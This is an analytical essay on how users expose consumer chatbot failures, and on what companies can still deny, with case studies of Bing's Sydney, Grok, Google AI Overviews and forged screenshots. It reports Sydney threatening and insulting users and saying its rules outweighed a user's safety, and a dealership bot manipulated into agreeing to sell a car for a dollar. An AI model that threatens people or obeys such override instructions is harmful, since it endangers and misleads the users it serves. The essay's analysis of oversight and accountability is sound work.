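# Public exposure of chatbot failures and the limits it sets on concealment

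## What chatbot users can see and what a company can hide

A consumer chatbot is a program that talks with members of the public in writing or speech. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others run rivals. All of these products sometimes invent sources, get sums wrong, insult people or encourage them in foolish plans. The users who see these failures do not work for the company and have not agreed to keep them secret, so anyone who receives a bad answer can publish a screenshot of it within a minute.

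Chatbots expose their faults more readily than most products do, because many of those faults appear in the text the customer reads. A driver, by contrast, cannot see a weak weld in a car's frame, and the manufacturer may know about it for years before anyone outside does. *Public observability* is the degree to which people outside a company can see how its system behaves by using it. A *public failure* is a failure that occurs in a product ordinary people use and that at least one of them can see. Users have been publishing such failures since at least February 2023, when users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot posted the threats and declarations of love it had produced under the name Sydney. It is harder to say how far this limits what a company can deny, because users see only a small part of what produces an answer.

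A very large number of people could witness a chatbot failure. At a press briefing on December 2, 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying customers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In its first such announcement, in November 2023, OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users. These are the company's own numbers, and they count people rather than conversations.

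### The layers behind an answer

A chatbot user sees a text box and, a few seconds later, a reply. In between, the message passes through several pieces of software that the company controls.

A *system prompt* is text that gives a chatbot its developer's standing instructions, and the user normally does not see it. It can set the tone, supply today's date or put a subject off limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of a developer (a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models), and a developer's above the user's. OpenAI writes there that users "may not be aware of any developer or system messages". So somebody who asks a furniture shop's assistant about a refund may be talking to a model that follows instructions from two companies, without seeing either set.

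A company can also change its chatbot by changing only the system prompt. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI altered the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, then one of the models in ChatGPT, to make its default personality more conversational. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes the intended effect but does not give the wording. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* points to a commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Customers cannot read those messages, so they can only judge whether OpenAI keeps that promise by the chatbot's answers.

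A company can also hide which model answers a message. ChatGPT uses a changing set of models, and since the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, a *router*, a program that picks a model for each message, has made some of the choices. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it used the router to move conversations with signs of acute distress to models better able to handle them, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Users may have no reason to ask, however. In March 2026 the company made a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, the fallback for paying customers who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and left it out of the model menu. *Silent routing* is the practice of passing a message to a different model from the one the user selected without telling the user.

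*Safety classifiers* are separate programs, often smaller models, that score questions and answers for forbidden content such as weapons instructions. Depending on the score, the system may block an answer, cut it short or flag the conversation for the company. The user sees at most the result, and usually cannot tell whether a refusal came from a classifier or from the model itself. The company can count flags across many conversations, which no single user can do. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

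The model itself is a very large file of numbers on the company's computers, and the company can adjust the settings it runs with. One setting controls how long a "reasoning" model works on a problem before it replies. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because, it said, users preferred faster responses. It also shortened a third, called Extended, which it said was unintentional, and restored it on February 4. For those 25 days, customers who chose Extended got less reasoning than before, though the setting's name had not changed.

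Users also see little of what the model writes while it reasons. OpenAI calls this text the hidden chain of thought and shows users at most a summary. It says it withholds the full text because it may contain material that breaks the company's rules, such as a forbidden answer that the model leaves out of its reply, and because competitors could learn from it.

Users do see the displayed answer, their own messages, and sometimes a message from a tool such as a web search. But when a conversation grows too long for the model to process whole, ChatGPT drops parts of it, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know which parts the model can still see. A user who complains that the chatbot "forgot" an allergy has seen the failure but may not know why it happened.

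Failures are harder for users to see in products that act on their own. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced *dots*, agents that run all the time without a prompt, and it has since extended them to its $20-a-month plan. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that they watch a user's email and calendar for changes the user may have missed and browse websites on a remote machine. A dot's profile lists its current tasks, but if the dot overlooks an important email, nothing appears on the screen.

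### One fault in three places

If a model recommends ten times the right dose of paracetamol for a small child, who learns of the error depends almost entirely on where it happens.

A parent who asks a consumer chatbot about a product can check the answer against the box, photograph the screen, ask again and have a friend try the same question. If the answer is wrong, the company may learn of it from a newspaper, and it can't control whether the parent speaks out.

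Companies and their contractors put many thousands of questions to a model before they release it, to find faults such as advice to take a dangerous dose. The answers are kept on file, and the only people who see them are employees and outsiders who usually work under contract. The company can correct a fault without telling anyone, which will often be entirely proper, or it may mention the fault in a system card, the safety report that many developers issue with a new model. A laboratory record is much better evidence than a parent's photograph of a single answer, because the testers know the exact input, every instruction that preceded it and the model's settings, and they can run the question a thousand times to find out how often it goes wrong.

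*Internal deployment* is a company's own use of a model that it has not released and may never release. Staff may have such a model write software or run experiments, and a mistake can destroy real work. Because the only witnesses are employees and people outside may not know the model exists, the public sees almost none of these failures unless an employee talks or the damage reaches someone else's systems.

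### The four things a company can deny

Concealment ranges from outright lies to press releases that omit embarrassing facts. It is easier to analyze as four things a company can dispute: the event (whether the failure happened), the cause (why it happened), the extent (how often, and to how many people) and prior knowledge (what the company already knew).

In the paracetamol case, the parent's saved conversation is more useful against some kinds of concealment than others. If the company denies that its chatbot gave the answer, the conversation is direct evidence against the denial. If the company blames a web page the chatbot consulted, when the real cause is last week's change to the system prompt, the conversation helps much less because it doesn't include the prompt. The parent also can't tell how widespread the error is, because the company has the logs of every conversation and the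 parent has only one. Reports from other parents can establish a minimum number of cases but not a rate, since nobody outside the company knows how many people asked the question and got a sound answer. Nor will the saved conversation show that a tester reported the same dose two months before release. That information comes out, if at all, through documents, employees or courts.

When OpenAI shortened its Extended setting, customers could have timed the answers and found that they were arriving sooner, but they have to rely on the company's word that the change was a mistake. There is no particular reason to doubt this, and the company published the correction itself. Still, the answers would have looked the same if OpenAI had made the cut deliberately to save computing costs.

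A company that gives an unconvincing explanation for a chatbot failure may be hiding a better one or may not have one. Engineers cannot always say why a model behaved as it did, because its behaviour comes from training rather than code written line by line. An outsider with a screenshot usually can't tell whether the company knows more than it has said.

### The steps from a failure to an answer

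A failure limits what a company can deny only after several things happen in sequence, and the process can stop at any of them. The examples are invented.

1. The failure happens in front of a user. An engineer's test copy advises her to mix bleach with ammonia, and she closes the file and goes to lunch.
2. The user recognises it as a failure. A tenant asks for a summary of his lease and never learns that the summary left out the penalty for moving early.
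3. Somebody records it. A cook hears the voice assistant recommend raw kidney beans for a salad, and by the time she has dried her hands she has lost the exact words.
4. Other people believe the record. A student posts a genuine screenshot of a threat, and the first forty replies call it a fake.
5. The record spreads. A widower shows his neighbour an appalling answer over the garden fence, and nobody else hears of it.
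6. Somebody traces the failure to the company responsible. An airline's assistant swears at a passenger, and no outsider knows whose model the airline rents.
7. The company answers. A newspaper prints the whole conversation, and the press office lets the phone ring.

Heavy use helps expose rare faults mainly by giving them many chances to occur and be noticed. The expected number of published cases a week is *N* × *f* × *r* × *c*, where *N* is the number of conversations that week, *f* the share in which the fault occurs, *r* the share of affected users who recognise it, and *c* the share of those who record and publish it. At one conversation per weekly user, which is surely too low, *N* is 1.2 billion, and a fault that occurs once in a million conversations would occur 1,200 times a week. If one affected user in a hundred recognises the fault and one in four of those publishes it, the expected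 number of published cases is three a week. A laboratory test of 10,000 conversations would have only about a 1% chance of encountering the same fault at all. Apart from the user count, these numbers are made up, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap between 1.2 billion conversations and 10,000.

By the same formula, if *r* is zero because the bad answer looks exactly like a good one, no cases are published, however many users there are. A very low *c* has a similar effect, and *c* depends partly on the form of the product, since text is easier to capture than sound. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, put the weekly users of its voice features, including dictation, at 250 million. In June 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its voice mode on rare occasions produced unintended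 sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music, none of which a screenshot can record.

The later steps depend less on how many people use a chatbot than on who takes an interest. Extra witnesses make a record easier to believe, especially when the failure is *reproducible*, meaning that other people can get it again with the same or a similar input. But they do not identify the supplier of a rented model, and they cannot force a company to reply. A company that ignores three obscure posts a week risks very little. If one of those posts reaches the evening news, silence starts to look like an admission, and the company will probably say something, though it can still choose what to say. "We have fixed the issue" admits that the failure happened but does not disclose its cause, its extent or who knew beforehand.

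Companies also disclose faults that no user has reported, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the o4-mini update based on its own monitoring. In such cases the public learns what the company decides to tell it. Users who had noticed nothing odd in o4-mini that week had no independent evidence for checking OpenAI's one-sentence notice.

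## How Microsoft's Bing failures became public

A user posted abusive replies from Microsoft's Bing chatbot on Microsoft's own website in November 2022, but hardly anyone reacted until the press reported the same behaviour three months later. A failure can be *visible*, meaning that somebody outside the company could find it, for months before it is *noticed*, meaning that somebody has found it, recognised it as a failure and told people who care.

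### How users test a system together

An *algorithm audit* is a test that puts many inputs into a system and compares the outputs to learn how it behaves. Experts usually run these tests, but *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes audits by ordinary users. It defines everyday algorithm auditing as the ways in which users "detect, understand, and/or interrogate problematic machine behaviors" while using a product. Shen and colleagues take these audits seriously because professional testers keep missing problems. In one case they cite, a team spent months removing racial and gender bias from image-captioning software, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

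Shen and colleagues divide an audit into four phases, and one of their main examples, from September 2020, went through all of them. In *initiation*, someone happens to notice a fault. A researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter to complain that Zoom had failed to recognise his Black colleague's face, and saw that Twitter's automatic preview had cropped the colleague out. In *awareness raising*, he tweeted about the cropping and others shared it. In *hypothesising and testing*, users posted a long image with Barack Obama at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and the preview showed McConnell. Somebody suggested that the software favoured McConnell's red tie, so users swapped the two men's ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Others tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs. In *remediation*, the press picked up the story, and Twitter, which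 had said it tested the software for bias before using it, promised to rely less on automatic cropping.

In January 2019, the same software had cropped two women's heads out of a group photograph while leaving the two men's heads in. One user pointed this out and a few people replied, some arguing over whether to blame the news site that had posted the photograph, but the discussion went no further. The people who started the two audits had similar numbers of followers, so reach doesn't explain why this case drew less attention. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 may have made users more alert to racial bias, but they leave the question open.

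The best-proved faults do not always get the most attention. From 2011, small businesses suspected the review site Yelp of hiding their good reviews when they refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forum, and close to 700 lawsuits followed, all of which failed because nobody could prove the bias. Guests of the hotel site Booking.com had much better evidence. They gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question, and the site computed a score of 2.5 out of 10. But they could talk to one another only in the hotel reviews, and the discovery got little publicity, though Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1.

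The study can't show how often a visible fault goes unnoticed. Shen and colleagues started from episodes they already knew and searched news sites and social media for more, which gave them 15 cases. That method will rarely find a fault that nobody discussed.

### A complaint on Microsoft's own forum

Microsoft began testing a chat feature for Bing in India in late 2020, under the codename Sydney. Its communications director, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed this to The Verge, and MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023) reprints her statement. Public tests inside Bing followed in 2021 in a few countries. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, later wrote that these were mostly India and Indonesia, and that the model had changed by "gradual iterations" from one called Turing-Megatron to the best that OpenAI had produced.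 His tweets are preserved in the comments under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a LessWrong post.

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Bing's chatbot was misbehaving, and included a transcript. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, its reply included "No one will listen to you or believe you." People largely ignored the complaint for the next three months.

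A Microsoft customer service representative replied that she was not sure she understood the post and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that another user wrote that the bot needed to be either removed or completely fixed. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus described another complaint he had found, dated December 5 and with the same mixture of scolding and emoticons, in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (2023).

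The audit therefore stopped at its second phase. Gupta had recognised the fault, recorded it and published it on a public page belonging to the company responsible. Yelp's forum had been enough for hundreds of business owners to organise, but they had money at stake, unlike the few people who complained about Sydney. A rude chatbot in a regional test of a search engine was also probably not much of a story before ChatGPT made chatbots famous.

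Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies in the thread were authentic, though they resembled those other users received later. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) notes that Gupta also swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it, and so partly influenced how the exchange went. Still, by Gupta's account, the trouble started with a comparison to a robot, which is hardly an attack.

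### February 2023

Microsoft presented the new Bing on February 7, 2023, and opened it to a limited group of testers. That week Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, told the Associated Press that Sydney was an early prototype tried in India and other smaller markets, and that references to the name would soon disappear. A reader quoted the interview in the comments under Marcus's article. The Indian test was therefore on record from the first days, but readers of the interview had no reason to search a support forum.

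Testers soon posted screenshots, one of which showed the chatbot insisting that the year was still 2022. It told Marvin von Hagen, who had published its hidden instructions, that those rules were more important than not harming him. It repeatedly insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, and then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, published the transcript of a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and told him that he did not really love his wife. When he tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then went back to declaring its love.

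Outsiders could not easily verify a single screenshot, as Silicon Republic noted at the time, but several users and news sites were reporting similar replies. The researcher Evan Hubinger gathered many of the examples in the LessWrong post, and readers there began to debate what kind of training could have produced them. Each report was also embarrassing on its own. Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that one instance can establish, such as a photo app labelling Black people "gorillas", from faults that only a comparison of many cases can establish, such as Yelp's alleged bias. Bing's threats and its comparison of a reporter to Hitler were of the first type.

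Microsoft published a review of the first week of testing, *The new Bing & Edge*, a little over a week after the launch. It reported testers in more than 169 countries, 71% of whom gave the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up". The company acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into replies that were unhelpful or did not match its designed tone. Microsoft said this happened because long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and because the model sometimes mirrors the user's tone. It added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would not run into it.

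The 71% figure has little bearing on the complaints because it measures how people rated Bing's answers, and most of those people presumably asked about things like films or recipes. A fault that a few hundred people encounter in the second hour of a conversation would barely change the figure, however serious it was.

About ten days after launch, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns, a limit it soon began to raise. When users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, Bing now replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. The cap also made it harder to check Microsoft's explanation, because outsiders could no longer hold the long sessions that Microsoft had blamed for the failures.

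### "Literally zero negative feedback"

On February 19, Parakhin tweeted that the episode had been "a genuine surprise". He wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining" and "literally zero negative feedback of this type". His team had been focusing on accuracy, security and what Microsoft calls responsible-AI issues.

Evidence against the claim emerged about a day later. On Monday, Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping firm Nomic, posted on Mastodon that someone had filed the same complaint on Microsoft's site in November. A reader sent this to Marcus, who at first took it for a hoax and then traced it to a page on Microsoft's website. Bloomberg, The Verge and others reported the story within the week, and Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

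By then, Gupta's post had been public for 89 days. It had not changed since November, but many people were now looking for early signs of Sydney, and a Microsoft executive had just made a statement that the post contradicted. This kind of evidence can also disappear. Willison (2023) notes in *20th February 2023*, a blog entry he updated in July 2025, that the forum has been taken down but an archived copy remains. If nobody had noticed the thread while it was up, there might be no copy.

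Matsakis thought Microsoft's executives could be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts. She criticised them more strongly for not revealing at the outset that they had tested the Bing chatbot in India, or what they had learned there, and for not expecting its behaviour, since Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, in 2016 after less than 24 hours of racist and sexist output.

### Could a laboratory have found it?

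After the New York Times conversation, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he welcomed having such a conversation in public, because such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". In its review of the first week, Microsoft said more mildly that it could not build such a product "solely in the lab". Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was still defending the launch in similar terms in a Wired interview that June.

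The forum thread damages Scott's defense of the February release. Microsoft did not need testers in 169 countries to learn that Sydney could tell people they were "irrelevant and doomed", because a small regional test had already produced that reply and someone working for Microsoft had read the complaint. The thread does not refute Scott's literal claim, since Gupta found the fault as a member of the public using a live product, not in a laboratory.

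Another problem for Scott's argument is that rare faults are not always hard to find. Yusuf Mehdi, another Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad conversations were "literally a handful of examples" among the million tester previews so far, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). Suppose he meant five, and each tester held one conversation. A laboratory that ran 10,000 ordinary conversations would then have only about a 5% chance of seeing a bad one, which is Scott's point. But Microsoft traced the problem to long sessions. If one tester in a thousand went past 15 questions (an invented figure), all five cases came from about 1,000 people, or one in 200. A laboratory that ran 1,000 long sessions would then have a better than 99% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

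Mehdi also said that Microsoft had not expected hours-long conversations that veered into personal territory. That suggests testers didn't look for the problem, rather than that they were unable to find it. The company did test before launch. Sarah Bird, who led its responsible-AI engineering, described a joint *red team* with OpenAI, a group that attacks a system to expose its faults. However, Parakhin's list of priorities does not include what happens when a user keeps arguing.

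Microsoft has a fair defence for not having predicted Sydney's behaviour, though it is a much weaker excuse given that the complaint was on the company's own website ten weeks before the launch. Testers can only look for faults they have thought of, and in 2022 it was not obvious that they should check whether a chatbot would declare its love for a journalist. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that a company that tries to anticipate every type of interaction may take so long that its competitors undercut it, although he also thought Microsoft had botched the release.

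How much Microsoft should have learned from the thread depends on which model Gupta was talking to. If it was an old one, the company could reasonably have hoped that its replacement would behave better. Roulston's statement mentions "earlier models" but is about the tests of late 2020, not those of November 2022. Later reporting makes it harder to assume that the model was an old one. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, which reported that Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, through Bing in India in 2022. The summary does not link Gupta's conversation to that test, and the dates alone can't show whether the two were connected.

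### What Microsoft could still deny

By mid-February, too many people had seen similar replies from Bing for Microsoft to deny the problem, and some of them were reporters with editors and full transcripts. The company acknowledged the problem in its own review, though in mild language. It was more guarded about Gupta's November exchange. When Fortune asked about it, Microsoft did not comment and pointed to a blog post by Ribas about very long chat sessions.

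Most of the evidence about the cause stayed with Microsoft. Confusion and mirrored tone may well explain when the replies went wrong, but not why this model produced threats and declarations of love when ChatGPT, built by Microsoft's partner OpenAI, mostly did not. One commenter on LessWrong guessed that Microsoft had skipped *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a stage of training that uses people's ratings of answers to shape a model's behaviour, and later said the guess had been confirmed. A reader of another post there, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #1*, complained long afterwards that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had given any explanation. Microsoft's first-week review had given one, but users could not test it.

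The number of cases was no easier to check. Mehdi's "handful" probably referred to the cases he had heard of, and only Microsoft had the logs that could have shown how many other testers had bad conversations with Sydney and told nobody. Screenshots could show that there were at least several cases, but the press could not establish much more.

Within a day, the forum thread disproved the claim that nobody had complained, but not the weaker claim that the people in charge had not known, because a forum complaint proves only that the company received it. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive responses of the kind users had described since November, according to The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose*. That is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's "genuine surprise", though he may not have known what every team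 was working on.

Other evidence of Microsoft's foreknowledge came from insiders. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year about rushing the technology into Bing without more training. According to HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn’t ready*, which relays the report, OpenAI's main worries included inaccurate or unhinged answers. According to a later Journal report, summarised by Windows Central, the Indian test of GPT-4 went ahead without approval from the two companies' joint safety board, and an independent member of OpenAI's board learned of it from an employee. The New Yorker's investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Bing's users in India could not have revealed this themselves, because nobody had told them they were talking to GPT-4.

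## What a screenshot proves

Deepa Gupta's record of her argument with Bing was on Microsoft's own website, but Fortune could not confirm that it was authentic. Most people who publish a chatbot failure post a screenshot on a social network, which is weaker evidence because it is only a picture of text.

Almost anyone can forge a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Web browsers include developer tools that let a user change the text on any page, so a forger can replace the chatbot's answer with an invented one and capture the screen. This takes about a minute, and the picture shows no sign of the change.

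A genuine screenshot can mislead too, because it shows only part of a conversation. In late 2023, Fast Company recounts, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, instructed its sales chatbot to agree with everything the visitor said, then got it to agree to sell a $76,000 Tahoe for one dollar. A screenshot of only the last exchange would suggest that the chatbot had offered that price unprompted. The full conversation shows a *provoked failure*, one that appears only when a user tries to cause it. Companies often respond to embarrassing screenshots by blaming this kind of "adversarial prompting". A screenshot also omits anything the chatbot has stored about the user from earlier chats.

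Asking a chatbot the same question a few times is a weak check on whether a screenshot is genuine. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random from the likelier options, so the same question can get different answers. If a fault appears with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a fault that appears one time in 50, ten attempts give an 18% chance, and a tester needs about 150 attempts to reach 95%. A sceptic who calls the screenshot a fake after two sensible answers would have had only a 4% chance of seeing such a fault.

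### Forgeries and real mistakes

In the spring of 2026, posts on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that McDonald's customer-service assistant would debug Python code. The Instagram posts all offered the same image as proof. A trending-news summary on X, written by xAI's chatbot Grok, described the tests as real and put the audience at 1.6 million views. An unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the images were probably fraudulent. A nearly identical story about Pepper, Chipotle's customer-service bot, had circulated in March. Sally Evans, who manages Chipotle's external communications, told the trade publication CIO that "the viral post was Photoshopped" and that Pepper neither uses generative AI nor has the ability to code.

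Evans's denial is stronger than the McDonald's one because she put her name to it and customers can test part of it by asking Pepper for code. The McDonald's denial rests on an anonymous source and an investigation that outsiders can't inspect. The best evidence against the McDonald's story is that only one image surfaced. If the bot had written code for strangers, some of those 1.6 million viewers would have tried it and posted their conversations.

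The story was plausible because other companies' bots had done much the same thing. Between late 2025 and early 2026, users got Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to answer questions unrelated to shopping, and Reddit users worked out that it ran on Anthropic's Claude.

Google had to deal with real and forged images at the same time. In May 2024 it released AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes above the search results, to everyone in the United States, and within about a week users were sharing absurd and dangerous examples. Google's *AI Overviews*, a post by its vice president Liz Reid, complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots" and said that the alarming overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. But Google also conceded that other examples were real, which ended any doubt about them. The question "How many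 rocks should I eat?" had produced an overview based on a satirical article, which a maker of geological software had republished on its website. Jokes on discussion forums had led to advice to use glue to stick cheese to pizza.

The press did not always separate the real images from the disputed ones. One disputed image showed an overview suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, and Google's denial about depression presumably covers it. Quartz nevertheless listed it among the viral answers in an article about Reid's post, and Android Authority also presented it as real. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* made the opposite mistake and reported that Google had called most of the images fake, which overstated Google's claim.

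Google encouraged anyone who saw the faked screenshots "to do a search themselves to check". But by then it had made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on the use of forum posts and tighter rules for health questions. A reader who searched that day and found no advice about bridges would have learned very little, because the result would have been the same if Google had recently removed a real answer. The rock answer, which Google admitted was real, may have been just as hard to find. Google could check its own records to see whether an overview had ever appeared, but readers had to rely on what Google told them.

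### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage that known fakes give to people who want to deny genuine evidence. When everybody knows that forgeries circulate, the claim that a real picture is fake becomes believable. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article about the International Criminal Court, adds that such a claim can be useful in a trial even if it never persuades the judges. A company might benefit similarly if reporters need two days to authenticate a screenshot and the story is no longer news by then.

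*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines a recording's credibility as the probability that it is genuine, given what people know about how common fakes are, and the liar's dividend as one minus that probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 real chatbot failures and 25 forgeries circulate as screenshots, and nobody can tell them apart. A reasonable reader gives each screenshot an 80% chance of being real, so the dividend is 20%. With 100 forgeries, the dividend rises to 50%.

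Proving that some failures are real makes the others easier to deny. The book makes this point about digitally signed recordings, but it also applies to screenshots. If 80 of the 100 real failures came with proof of authenticity, companies could no longer deny those 80. The pictures without proof would then include 20 real ones and 25 forgeries, so the dividend on a real but unproved failure would rise from 20% to about 56%.

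Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether people let liars off in this way. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement that dismissed the story as misinformation. One version of the statement stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

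The false claims raised support for the politician when the story was written. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the story without a response said they would not support the politician, against 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim. Across the four experiments, appealing to uncertainty raised support by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, and attacking opponents raised it by 0.21. The false claims were much less effective against video, raising support in only one of four comparisons, where the politician blamed opponents just after the 2022 elections.

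The effect on belief is less clear. In the last experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked whether the politician had "really said" the words. Of those who saw no response, 44% agreed, compared with 36% and 35% of those who saw the two kinds of false claim. The earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no significant change. In another experiment, false claims did better than an apology but not significantly better than a simple denial, so much of the benefit may come from denying the story in any way.

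Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that even video can be denied. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, mostly students in Germany, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, and asked them to imagine a claim online that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Participants who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. But every participant read one of the two responses, and an apology in effect confirms the drunkenness, so some of the gap is probably due to the apology lowering the scores. The experiment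 therefore can't show that lying works better than silence.

Neither team studied companies or screenshots. A screenshot is an image of text, so the results for written scandals are probably the closer guide. But companies have fewer devoted partisans than politicians do, and anyone can ask a chatbot the same question again, whereas nobody can make a politician repeat a remark. Schiff and colleagues also found that a fact-check after the politician's false claim erased the gain in support, although the gain in that experiment was small.

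### Stronger evidence

The list below ranks several kinds of evidence that can support or replace a screenshot, from weakest to strongest, by how well each proves that a company's product gave a particular answer.

1. **Repetition through the developer's programming interface.** An *application programming interface*, or API, lets a programmer's software send messages to a model directly. A researcher can use it to ask the suspect question a thousand times and count the bad answers, which gives a failure rate that no pile of screenshots can supply. But the API usually bypasses the consumer product's system prompt and router, so a fault that comes from either of them may never appear. The method is good at measuring a model's tendencies and poor at proving what the product told one person last Tuesday.
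2. **A journalist's own test.** A reporter who gets the same failure in the public product is a named witness with an editor to answer to. The Associated Press had evidence of this kind when Bing compared its own reporter to Hitler. If the reporter does not get the failure, that counts for much less, because it may be rare or the company may already have fixed it.
3. **A shared conversation link.** ChatGPT and some of its rivals let a user publish a conversation as a page on the company's own website. The company can hardly call that page a forgery, and readers can see what the user wrote earlier. The page can disappear, as Microsoft's forum did, so it is wise to save an archived copy.
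4. **Replies that the chatbot posts in public.** Grok has an account on X and answers people who address it there. When it began posting antisemitic replies in July 2025, Gizmodo could quote its dated posts directly. Strangers can read such a reply whether or not the person who prompted it wants them to. Musk's companies control both the chatbot and the site, however, and could delete the posts. Will Stancil, a civil rights researcher whom Grok described being raped in replies to several users, documented the harassment in screenshots on X and on the rival network Bluesky, as CNN reported.
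5. **Server logs obtained in court.** The company's own records may include the whole conversation, the model version, the system prompt in force and the number of other people who got similar answers. They are the only evidence on this list that can also settle the cause and the extent. But somebody needs grounds to sue, the case may take years, and the company may already have deleted the logs in the ordinary course of business.

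A company can settle whether a screenshot is real by confirming the failure, and it has more reason to do so when many people can get the same result. In February 2025, several X users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), the xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this and blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. A system prompt applies to many conversations, so other users could find the same instruction and the company had little room to deny it.

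### Grok's word salad

A fault that comes and goes is much harder to prove. On Wednesday, August 19, 2026, or perhaps a day or two earlier, Grok Lite, a web version of the Grok chatbot, began giving users nonsense. One user asked for a PDF and got several paragraphs of unconnected words, including "planets" and "cheese". Another typed "balls" and received a reply that began "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". According to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, a user also found that Grok's source links led to websites about reinforcement learning research. TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web* describes replies that started sensibly and then turned into nonsense. The mobile apps seemed unaffected, and the complaints had stopped by Friday.

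TechCrunch tried and failed to reproduce the fault. A reporter who starts a few conversations will probably miss a rare fault, and a fault confined to certain servers or accounts is even easier to miss. So TechCrunch's failure is weak evidence that the users were wrong and only slightly better evidence that the fault was uncommon.

The complaints are fairly convincing. They came from several people within a few days, concerned the same version of Grok and described the same peculiar kind of failure. Gibberish would be an odd thing to forge, since a hoaxer seeking attention could have invented something far more scandalous. TecnoAndroid notes that ChatGPT produced similar nonsense in 2024, so the fault was also technically plausible. Any one of the screenshots could be fake, but it is very unlikely that all of them are.

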